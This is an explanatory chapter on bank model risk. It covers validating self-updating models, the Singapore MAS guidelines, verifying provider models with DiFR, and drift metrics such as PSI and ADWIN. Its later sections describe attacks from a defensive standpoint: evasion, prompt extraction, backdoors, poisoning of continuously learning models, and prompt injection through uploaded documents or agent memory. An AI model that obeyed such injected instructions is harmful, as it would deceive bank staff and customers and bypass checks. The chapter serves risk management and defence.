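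### Validating the procedure that produces the updates

Validators can examine the procedure that creates new versions of the model, since they can't write a full report on a new version every night. The bank sets out in advance what the software may change, how it tests each candidate version and what happens if a test fails. A change outside those limits goes back to the validators.

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes controls of this kind at banks in Singapore. A bank has to justify automatic updating and define what the software may update. In one example, the software may retrain the model on recent data but may not change its architecture or its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size). Models that update automatically also get extra checks on data quality and drift, and stricter alert thresholds. According to the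 Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), routine retraining may need only a performance check, but a fundamental change of architecture or training technique may need in-depth revalidation.

For a fraud model that retrains every night, the procedure might work like this:

1. The software checks the day's data and stops if, say, the batch is half its usual size or the share of fraud labels has tripled.
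2. It trains a candidate with the approved architecture and settings.
3. It tests the candidate on new cases and on the library of old ones, and compares the results with the original model and the minimum standard.
4. The candidate runs as a shadow model, scoring live payments while the current version makes the decisions.
5. If the candidate passes, it takes over, and the bank stores the previous version in case it needs to go back.

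Shadow running shows where two versions disagree before the disagreement affects anyone. If they differ on 150 of 10,000 payments, analysts can look at those 150. Shadow running doesn't always show which version is right, because the bank may have to wait for the outcome, and may never see one for a payment that the current version blocks. The shadow period also reduces the benefit of frequent updates. If it lasts two weeks, the live version of a model that retrains nightly has always been trained on data at least two weeks old. Some banks in the MAS review used a related method, forward testing, in which a model runs on a limited set of live data or with a limited group of users before full release.

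Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of a model, requires more than a copy of the code. The banks in the review kept versions of the data, hyperparameters and trained weights. An agent's memory and documents need to be versioned too, because restoring last week's weights won't remove a bad note the agent saved yesterday. If faulty data caused the problem, the bank must also remove it from the training set, or the next update will cause the same problem again.

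Validators can test the update procedure before launch by running it on historical data. They start with the data the bank had in, say, January 2019, let the software update the model each night through the following years, and examine the versions it produces. They can repeat the run with a duplicated batch, a week of missing labels, or an old fraud scheme that returns after two years. These runs show how such problems affect the procedure's results, which testing any single version cannot.

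The main objection is that a sound procedure can still produce a bad model. Suppose 1% of nightly updates are seriously faulty and the tests catch 90% of those. Over 250 updates a year, the procedure would produce an average of 2.5 faulty versions, and one would get through about every four years. It takes a lot of historical runs to rule out a rate like this. Even if 500 simulated updates produced no faulty version, the 95% upper bound would be 0.6% per update, or about 1.5 faulty versions a year before testing. That bound also assumes the trials are independent, but each nightly version is almost a copy of the one before. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, makes the problem worse because the attacker can design the corruption to pass the tests.

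The objection is a good reason to test individual versions as well as the procedure. A bank could, for example, require a full validation whenever the current version decides more than 3% of cases differently from the last fully validated version. Small updates would then trigger a validation once their combined effect passed that threshold, even if none looked important alone.

### The Singapore guidelines

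In November 2025, MAS moved from describing good practice to setting expectations by proposing guidelines on AI risk management. The guidelines build on the 2024 review and cover testing, monitoring and change management (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2025). According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the draft called for documentation detailed enough for an independent reviewer to understand a system and "potentially replicate" its implementation and results.

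ASIFMA objected that reproducing results is unrealistic for ordinary machine learning and even harder for continuously updated models. It asked MAS to focus on processes and on whether an outsider can audit the methods, which amounts to validating the procedure. The objection is too broad for models that a bank trains itself. A bank that stores each version can replay an old decision, and if it also records every batch of data and random seed, it can come close to repeating the training. The objection is much stronger for a supplier's model, because the supplier controls those records.

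MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* lists monitoring and change management among the expected controls. The requirements on life-cycle controls take effect on 7 October 2028, a year after those on oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Press accounts mention no separate rule for models that update automatically. The 2024 paper covers these models in more detail, so its list of controls is a reasonable starting point for a bank in Singapore, although MAS presented it as good practice, not a requirement.

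### When a provider changes the model

The final guidelines hold a bank accountable for AI that a third party develops or runs. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that a bank should consider contingency plans for unexpected behavior before it adopts such a tool. The bank has to know that something has changed to use those plans in time. Most banks in the 2024 review had arranged for providers to notify them of new versions, but MAS noted that a provider may not report changes it considers immaterial. Some banks were adding notification clauses to their contracts.

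Providers' changes to their models became a public controversy in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In the first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

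Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried non-primes, they found that the newer GPT-4 had mostly switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". The newer version had also put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running directly, and the original researchers had not checked whether the programs were correct. In a revised test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a smaller but still substantial drop.

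Those models are long obsolete, but both sides' points still matter to a bank. A formatting change can break payment software that reads a model's output, even if the model is as capable as before. A test set in which every case has the same right answer can make a change in the answer the model tends to give look like a collapse in capability.

Providers can also change a model's behavior by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English requests contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions had only a 61% to 72% match with a reference version's use of tools. A contract clause on new versions would not have helped in the first case,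 because the provider did not know about the fault.

Their own method tests whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Simply repeating a request can't settle this, because rounding can change the answer even on the right model. The main version of the method, Token-DiFR, is for servers that sample as SGLang does, by adding seeded random amounts to the token scores. It works as follows:

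1. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the tester knows.
2. The tester feeds the request and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position. The copy always works from the provider's own earlier tokens, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
3. The tester adds the random amounts from the same seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
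4. If the provider chose a different token, the tester records the gap between the two totals, up to a maximum. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.
5. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from trusted runs on acceptable hardware.

Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01 but is a much less likely explanation for a gap of 1.5. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a dishonest or faulty provider could deviate little without being detected.

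Cutting a model's weights to four bits is a common way to make it cheaper to run. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished models altered this way from the correct model with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the probability that a random sample from the altered model gets a higher score than a random sample from the correct one.) For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect smaller deviations, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the trusted runs came from two types of GPU, because the trusted results then varied more. A bank that accepts many kinds of hardware will therefore have more difficulty detecting small changes.

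Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the model, so a bank can use it on an open model that another company hosts but not on a closed model whose weights it can't obtain. For open models, the bank doesn't need the provider's help, because it can send requests at temperature zero, which involves no seed. A second version, Activation-DiFR, detects four-bit weights from two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed records of the model's internal calculations. Those records do not prove that the provider chose the tokens properly.

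A bank using a closed model has only the model's answers to test. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues that needs only two collections of answers to compare. When it approves the model, a bank could collect several answers to each of a fixed set of requests, then collect new ones every week and test whether both collections come from the same distribution. A difference would indicate that the service had changed, but the new answers might be just as good, so the bank would then have to rerun its own tasks and compare the results with its baseline.

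## Natural drift and how it is measured

An unchanged model can become less accurate when its customers or the economy change. Two quantities describe this drift. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs X, such as applicants' incomes, debts and occupations. P(Y|X), which a scorecard estimates, is the probability of an outcome Y, such as default, for an applicant with inputs X.

### Input drift, outcome rates and concept drift

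Input drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose salaried applicants default at a rate of 2% and self-employed applicants at 5%. A lender with 80% salaried applicants has an average default rate of 2.6%. It then advertises to tradespeople, the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50%, and the average rises to 3.5%. The lender's scorecard still gives the right default probability for each applicant, but the lender will lose more money if it doesn't adjust its prices.

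The outcome rate, P(Y), can also change because more future defaulters apply, even if they look the same on paper as earlier defaulters. Suppose a competitor tightens its checks, and the people it refuses come to this lender instead. The share of applicants who will default rises from 3% to 6%. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, use Bayes' rule to relate P(Y|X) to the outcome rate. In terms of odds, the rule is

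odds of default given x = [P(x | default) / P(x | repay)] × [P(default) / P(repay)]

The first ratio stays the same, and the second rises from 3/97 to 6/94, a factor of 2.06. An applicant who had a 2.8% probability of default now has a 5.6% probability. Every score is too low, but the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, so the bank can correct the scores by adding one constant to all of them.

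Concept drift is any change in P(Y|X). Suppose borrowers with fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages both default at 2%. Interest rates then rise, and the variable-rate borrowers start to default at 5%. New applications look the same as before, but a scorecard that treats the two groups alike now underestimates the risk of variable-rate borrowers, and adjusting every score by the same constant won't correct it. The competitor's refusals also changed P(Y|X), so they caused concept drift too, but of a kind that is easier to fix.

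Names for these changes vary. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) calls a change in the inputs "data drift". Many researchers call it "virtual drift" and call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift. A bank should therefore check the definition before relying on a claim that software detects concept drift.

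One event can change both a model's inputs and what those inputs mean. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's file for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to each. The scorecard then rates many people as riskier, although their risk hasn't changed, because three enquiries now indicate the same risk as two did before.

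The COVID-19 pandemic combined several kinds of drift. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to more than 14% in April, so recent job losses became far more common among borrowers. In earlier recessions, job losses had led to defaults. This time the government sent households money, raised unemployment benefits and let many borrowers postpone mortgage and student-loan payments, and delinquencies on many kinds of consumer credit fell. A model fitted to earlier recessions would have predicted too many defaults. The relief law also required lenders that postponed payments to keep reporting borrowers as current if they had been current before. A borrower with a clean payment record was therefore not necessarily making payments, and the meaning of a clean record changed again when the relief ended.

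### What inputs alone cannot reveal

When variable-rate borrowers become riskier but the mix of applicants stays the same, the distribution of applications does not change. A test that uses only the inputs, or scores that the model computes from them, is therefore just as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if P(Y|X) had not changed. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, its chance of detecting this drift is also 1%.

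Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million loans that the US company Lending Club made over 11 years. When he altered only the outcomes, none of his four measures (the distributions of scores and of inputs, and two measures of the model's confidence) changed in any period. The design guaranteed this, since none of the measures uses outcomes. When he altered the inputs, his measure of input drift rose sharply. The test confirms the argument but does not show how often lenders face drift in outcomes alone.

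Many real changes affect the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector without labels can find drift when the inputs change, either alone or together with their relation to outcomes. Monitoring inputs is therefore worthwhile, especially since outcomes arrive late, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a scorecard still works.

To separate the two kinds of drift once outcomes arrive, Sudjianto and Zhang propose matching each new case with the most similar cases from the model's development data, then comparing the model's errors on the two sets. If the errors have similar distributions, the model is still right about applicants of that type, and a fall in its overall accuracy probably comes from input drift. If the distributions differ, P(Y|X) has probably changed. The method needs close matches, so it can't tell the two kinds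 of drift apart for a group the bank has never lent to.

### The population stability index

Banks most often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides an input or a score into bins, such as five income bands, and compares the share of cases in each bin then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so every bin adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose each of five bins held 20% of applicants when the bank built its scorecard:

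| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a PSI above 0.25 means a substantial change. A total of 0.030 is well below the 0.1 threshold.

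However, two samples from an unchanged population also differ by chance, and the customary levels ignore this. If the samples contain n and m cases, the average PSI from chance alone is approximately

(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With 200 cases in each sample, the five bins give an average of 0.04, more than the observed 0.030. With 10,000 in each, they give 0.0008, and the same 0.030 is almost certainly a real shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a proof that PSI, suitably rescaled, follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, so a bank can also calculate how high PSI goes by chance:

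| Cases in each sample | Average PSI from chance | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 |

PSI also depends on the number of bins. With 200 cases in each sample, an unchanged population has about a 35% chance of a PSI above 0.1 when ten bins are used, and about a 4% chance with five.

*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that banks use the customary thresholds for the index without considering their error rates. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) says that banks following these thresholds would replace models too often when samples are small and not often enough when samples are large. It proposes a replacement statistic whose thresholds depend on the sample size, the number of risk categories and the amount of change the bank can tolerate.

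### Significant is not the same as harmful

In large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a development sample of 100,000 people, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size with 50.5% men. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would rebuild a scorecard because of a change of half a percentage point.

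PSI also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad for the bank. Suppose the five bins are score bands, from riskiest to safest, with default rates of 8%, 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The shift in the example moves applicants toward the safest band and lowers the average default rate from 3.8% to 3.4%. If the new shares were in the opposite order, with 25% in the riskiest band and 15% in the safest, PSI would still be 0.030, but the average default rate would rise to 4.2%.

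Drift in two inputs can also cancel out. If applicants have higher incomes but larger debts than before, their average score may stay the same, so du Pisanie and colleagues warn against judging stability by the average probability of default. The bank has to monitor the inputs separately, which means more tests and more false alarms. PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other, for example when a bank starts accepting applications by phone.

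du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for explaining a shift to managers, the overlap between the two distributions. The bank takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds up the results. In the example, the overlap is 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 93%, so 7% of applicants would have to change bins to restore the old distribution.

### Three other detectors

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a number, such as income, without needing bins. For every possible income, the bank works out what share of each sample earns that much or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

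D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

At the upper edges of the five bins above, the old cumulative shares are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, and the new ones are 15, 33, 53, 75 and 100%. The largest gap is 7 points, so D is 0.07 if no larger gap occurs inside a bin. At the 5% level, D has to exceed about 0.136 with 200 cases in each sample and 0.019 with 10,000, so a D of 0.07 is significant only with the larger samples, which matches the conclusions from PSI. The test needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit an input such as the channel through which a customer applied.

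PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test normally examine one input at a time and can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all applicants are self-employed and half want a large loan. Last year the self-employed wanted the large loans, and this year the salaried do. Each input on its own has a PSI of zero. A classifier trained to tell old data from new can detect the change:

1. The bank takes equal numbers of old and new cases and labels them "old" and "new".
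2. It trains a classifier on half of them to predict the label from the inputs.
3. It tests the classifier on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and an AUC near 1 means that the two periods are easy to tell apart.

A classifier that tells two periods apart has to leave out dates, application numbers and other inputs that only ever increase, because they separate any two periods perfectly. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) makes this point and tests one such classifier, D3. D3 detected a change in the inputs after 1,000 cases but missed every change that affected only P(Y|X).

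Oda's own method adds a second classifier, which uses the outcome as well as the inputs. In the mortgage example, the first classifier can't tell old loans from new ones. The second does slightly better, because a variable-rate loan that defaulted is more likely to be new. If only the inputs have changed, knowing the outcome doesn't help, so the gap between the two classifiers' performance measures concept drift. When old and new inputs barely overlap, the method reports that they can't be compared. In 40 runs on artificial data, it had no false alarms and no misses, which still allows for an error rate of up to about 9%. It also depends on outcomes arriving promptly. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, the method detected concept drift exactly 1,000 cases later.

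ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, uses only a model's errors. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It works as follows:

1. The software records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and adds it to a window of recent results.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different places, and compares the error rates of the two parts.
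3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the oldest results.
4. Otherwise it keeps everything, so the window grows for as long as the error rate is stable.

In the basic version, the threshold for parts of n₀ and n₁ results is

√(ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / (2m)), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

and δ sets the tolerated rate of false alarms. Suppose the older part has 4,000 results with 5% errors, and δ is 1%. After 100 newer results, the error rate has to differ by 27 points to raise an alarm. After 1,000, a difference of 9.5 points is enough. A rise from 5% to 15% would therefore go undetected for roughly 900 cases. Software normally uses a sharper threshold that allows for how little a low error rate varies, and so reacts sooner.

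ADWIN can detect concept drift even when the inputs haven't changed, but a lender that waits a year to observe defaults gets the alarm at least a year late. An alarm also doesn't prove that P(Y|X) has changed. When the lender above attracted more self-employed applicants, its default rate rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, although every predicted probability was still right. If the lender counts each default on an approved loan as an error, ADWIN could eventually raise an alarm.

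### When the inputs are text

An application built on a language model receives questions, complaints or documents, which have no obvious bins. A bank can instead turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists comparing embeddings as one technique for detecting a change in meaning. A bank could also train a classifier to tell last month's embeddings from this month's. Either method can show that customers' messages have changed, but someone then has to read a sample to find out how.

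Labels are easier to interpret. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a system at Microsoft that monitors an assistant for office documents, used by hundreds of millions of people. Privacy rules stop the developers from reading users' requests. A language model inside the protected system therefore describes each request on 21 dimensions, such as its purpose, its formality and the length of answer it calls for, and only these descriptions leave the system. The developers compare the share of each label in live requests with its share in their test set, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

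distance = √( [½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(O‖M)] / ln 2 )

P and O are the two sets of shares, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × ln(p/m) over all labels. The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no label in common. For the five bins above, the distance is 0.073.

To make such numbers meaningful, the system shuffles the test set's shares among the labels 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. It then scores the match as 1 minus the ratio of the actual distance to that average, with a minimum of 0. A score above two-thirds counts as good. Experts weight the dimensions by importance, and the system reduces the weight of a dimension that largely repeats another. Shuffling doesn't correct for small samples. This hardly matters to Microsoft, but a bank with 200 complaints a week would have to allow for chance separately, as with PSI.

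A bank would also need thresholds set for the measure it uses. Sudjianto and Zhang give PSI as another name for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance. But in the five-bin example the divergence is about 0.005 and PSI is 0.030, so a bank that applied PSI's alarm level of 0.1 to the divergence would miss most shifts.

If the model that assigns the labels changes, customers will seem to have changed even if they haven't. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, faces a similar problem because it uses a language model to score results. To guard against it, the system records the scoring model's identity, the mean and median scores and the share of results that raised an alert after every run, and compares the run with baselines from two periods. A bank can also have the current model relabel a stored set of old messages, just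 as it would re-test a judge on stored answers.

Concept drift affects text applications too. Suppose a new rule gives customers 90 days instead of 60 to dispute a payment, and nobody updates the documents that a bank's AI assistant uses. Customers ask the same question in the same words, but the right answer has changed. The bank can detect this by grading the assistant's answers, provided the grader knows the new rule, but not by comparing new customer messages with old ones.

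### How reliable detectors are

Recent benchmarks suggest that most alarms from common detectors are false. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real data streams, including electricity prices and readings from gas sensors. They shuffled each stream to remove any existing drift and introduced one change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each type of change. One type relabeled the cases of one class, which changes P(Y|X) and leaves the inputs alone. When they introduced this change gradually, four of the detectors performed as follows:

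| Detector | Data it uses | Recall (share of drifts found) | Precision (share of alarms that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 59% | 23% |
| ADWIN | Errors | 27% | 5% |
| GMA | Errors | 100% | 8% |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 0% | 0% |

GMA found every drift because it raised alarms almost constantly. ABCD(X) failed here for the reason given above, but it was the best detector when the researchers rearranged the inputs. Sudden changes were generally easier to find than gradual ones. Most detectors did better after the researchers tuned their settings on other data streams.

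These precision figures would not carry over directly to a bank. Each stream contained a single drift, which began only after at least half the data had passed, leaving plenty of time for false alarms. The same detector would have higher precision at a bank whose data drifted more often. In other respects the test was easier than banking, because the detectors received every outcome immediately and shuffling had removed seasonal patterns that could set off an alarm.

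The choice of model also affects the results. Iovine and colleagues used three detectors to monitor the errors of three models on the same artificial stream with gradual drift. They scored each detector by multiplying the share of drifts it found by the ratio of the average time between false alarms to the average detection delay. DDM scored highest of the three detectors with one model, at 29.6, and lowest with another, at 1.1. Another detector, ADWIN, missed between 20% and 40% of the drifts, depending on the model.

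Cerqueira and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same across five models on the electricity data, but their results include a large exception. The Page–Hinkley test, which adds up errors above the usual rate, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of zero with two of the models and 0.78 with a third. A bank therefore can't rely on a detector's published ranking. It can repeat the experiment on its own records by taking a quiet year of loans, changing the outcomes for one group of borrowers from a known date, then counting the alarms before that date and measuring the delay until the first alarm after it.

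## How attackers change a model's data and results

An attacker changes a bank's data to influence its model and get a payment through, a loan approved or a refund paid. Recessions and school holidays also change the data, but they do so regardless of which model the bank uses. The damage an attacker can do depends on what the system accepts from outsiders and what it reveals to them.

### What outsiders can influence

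| System | What outsiders supply | What they see | What may become training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application portal | Stated income, documents, the time of applying | Approval or refusal, price, main reasons for a refusal | Repayments and defaults |
| Payment-fraud filter | Amount, payee, time and device | Whether the payment goes through | Disputes, and payments that nobody disputes |
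| Customer chatbot | Messages and attachments | The whole answer | Conversations, ratings and saved notes |

Outsiders control only some of a model's inputs. An applicant can enter any income, but payment history comes from a credit bureau, and a clean five-year history normally takes five years to build. A scorecard that depends mostly on what applicants enter is therefore easier to manipulate than one that depends mostly on bureau records.

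### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it produce particular wrong results, or extract confidential information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, getting around the restrictions on a model's use.

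An attacker may be able to control the training data, control the inputs to a deployed model, or query the model by submitting inputs and seeing the results. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to query it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Most loan applicants know about as little as a black-box attacker, but a former employee who remembers which inputs the scorecard uses is a gray-box attacker.

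The taxonomy leaves attacks that resemble ordinary cyberattacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. For example, it covers how an attacker alters a bank's training labels, but not how the attacker broke into the database.

### Evasion

In evasion, an attacker shapes an input so that a deployed model produces the wrong output. The attacker has to control some of the inputs and have some idea of what the model flags as suspicious, but doesn't need access to the model or its training data.

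Researchers first studied evasion mainly in spam filters and images. An attacker can change many pixels in an image slightly without a person noticing. A fraudster has less freedom, because an altered payment still has to deliver money to the right account. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs in fields with such constraints. For example, a laboratory attack might raise an applicant's income but leave both the debt and the debt-to-income ratio unchanged.

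Consider a filter that flags 200 of 10,000 payments a week, including 50 of the 60 that are fraudulent. A fraud ring changes how 20 of its payments look, and the filter lets them through. The bank's measurements respond very differently:

- The number of flags falls from 200 to 180. By chance alone, the difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 20, so this looks like an ordinary week.
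- The inputs hardly change. If the 20 payments move from one of five equal bins to another, the population stability index is about 0.00004, one-twentieth of what chance produces on average in samples of this size.
- The filter's results on stored test cases stay exactly the same, because the filter hasn't changed.
- Missed frauds triple, from 10 to 30. This is far outside normal variation, but the bank finds out only when customers dispute the payments, which can take weeks.

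The best evidence therefore arrives last, and it's incomplete if some customers never notice the fraud.

### Probing through repeated queries

An attacker with only query access can try to learn what a model treats as suspicious by submitting many inputs and comparing the results. Each attempt reveals more if the system returns a score instead of a yes or no. A lender that tells refused applicants the main reasons, as US lenders must, also gives useful information to anyone probing the model.

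According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. That figure comes from research, and a bank's payment system is harder to query than a test model because each attempt needs an account and may cost money. But a bank that monitors only its total payment volume could miss even 1,000 attempts. Spread over 100 days, they would add ten payments a day to an average of about 1,430, and the daily total varies by about 38 by chance alone.

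Probing mainly changes the pattern of requests. More of them are nearly identical, more fall close to the decision threshold, and more refusals are followed by a slightly altered second attempt. Probing may not change accuracy or fraud losses, since the test payments can be small or even legitimate. Honest customers also retry declined payments, so the pattern is suspicious only when it is more frequent or systematic than usual.

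Repeated queries can also help an attacker build a copy of the model. The copy's parameters won't be exactly the same, but it may give similar results, and the attacker can experiment on it without the bank seeing anything. Vassilev and colleagues say copying is often a step toward other attacks. A chatbot may also reveal its prompt, the written instructions it was given. In one experiment they cite, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset, so a bank should not rely on its prompt staying secret.

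### Poisoning

To poison a model's training data, an attacker needs some control over that data, and sometimes over the labels. In fraud detection, outsiders partly control the labels because a bank usually records a payment as legitimate if nobody disputes it.

How easily a bank can detect an attack depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to make a model useless has to damage its results on many kinds of cases. Vassilev and colleagues say a bank can therefore usually detect this kind of attack by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, but the damaged model may already be in use by then.

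Targeted poisoning changes the model's results on only a few chosen cases or one type of case. If that type makes up 0.2% of payments and the model gets every one of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. A random test set of 1,000 payments would contain two such cases on average and have a 14% chance of containing none. The error rate for that type rises a great deal, but the bank will see this only if it measures that type separately.

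In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, a particular pattern in the input. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and a later input that contains the trigger. Until the trigger appears, the model can pass every ordinary test. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, an unusual merchant code that always accompanies legitimate payments could be a trigger, or it could belong to a real merchant with honest customers.

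An attacker can also alter the model itself, for example through a supplier. To the bank, this would look like a version change, and tests on stored cases could detect it only if they included cases the attacker had targeted.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same prompt, so an attacker can insert instructions into the data. This is called prompt injection. The attacker must be able to supply some of that data and know or guess that a model will read it, but doesn't need to know how the model works.

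The user may be the attacker, such as an applicant who uploads a bank statement containing text addressed to the lender's AI agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. For example, a bank employee might ask an assistant to summarize a supplier's contract that contains hidden instructions to leave out a fee. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which indirect injection produced false summaries, suppressed sources and made agents carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

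A prompt injection changes the model's answer and may change the steps an agent takes, such as making it skip a credit-bureau check. The model's weights and the bank's own prompt stay the same. One altered document among 5,000 will also have almost no effect on the average length, topic or wording of the system's inputs. Some injections instead make the model do long, pointless tasks, which raises response times and computing costs.

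An injection is harder to confirm when a model's output varies between runs. If hidden text changes the answer in 30% of runs, a single rerun of the same document has a 70% chance of looking normal, and five reruns have a 17% chance of all looking normal (0.7⁵). A bank that reruns a suspicious case once and gets the right answer therefore has little evidence that the document is clean.

### Why continuous learning raises the stakes

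If a frozen model wrongly approves a fraudulent payment, the error affects only that payment, and the attacker has to evade the model again next time. In a continuously learning model, the error can also affect later decisions. If nobody disputes the payment, the bank records it as legitimate and the model learns from it, so the evasion also poisons the training data, whether or not the attacker intended it.

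One payment can have a tiny effect on a model, so the danger comes from repetition. In the online fraud model described earlier, recording one missed fraud as legitimate lowers the starting estimate for foreign payments from 4.74% to 4.70%.

A single attack can have a lasting effect on an agent with memory. If the agent saves an injected instruction as a note, the bank's system is poisoned even though no training took place.

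Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents, and in all three the developers were updating the system with data from outsiders. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, updated it in real time from its conversations, and took it offline within a day because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would miss other spam. On VirusTotal, a service that collects malicious software, someone submitted similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify the family.

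Attackers can exploit the retraining that keeps a model up to date with natural drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial machinery whose operators retrain attack detectors as the machinery's normal readings change. An attacker who can feed in false readings during retraining can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

### How small contributions accumulate

A running average shows how this works. A payment filter keeps an average of the payments into an account and updates it after each one:

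new average = old average + 0.05 × (payment − old average)

Normal payments average $100 with a standard deviation of $20. The filter flags any payment more than $40 above the current average. Someone now makes only payments that are $20 above the current average. About 16% of normal payments would be at least that far above it, so no single payment looks unusual. But each one raises the average by 0.05 × 20 = $1, and the limit rises with it:

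| Biased payments so far | Average | Highest payment not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $140 |
| 20 | $120 | $160 |
| 50 | $150 | $190 |
| 100 | $200 | $240 |

A payment of $230 would have been 6.5 standard deviations above the original average. After 100 biased payments, the filter accepts it.

The attack's effect depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. If the attacker makes half of the payments and honest customers averaging $100 make the rest, the honest payments hold the average to about $120. If the attacker makes only 10% of the payments, the average levels off at about $102. A model that learns separately for each account is more exposed than one that learns from all customers together, because the account holder controls nearly all the data for that account.

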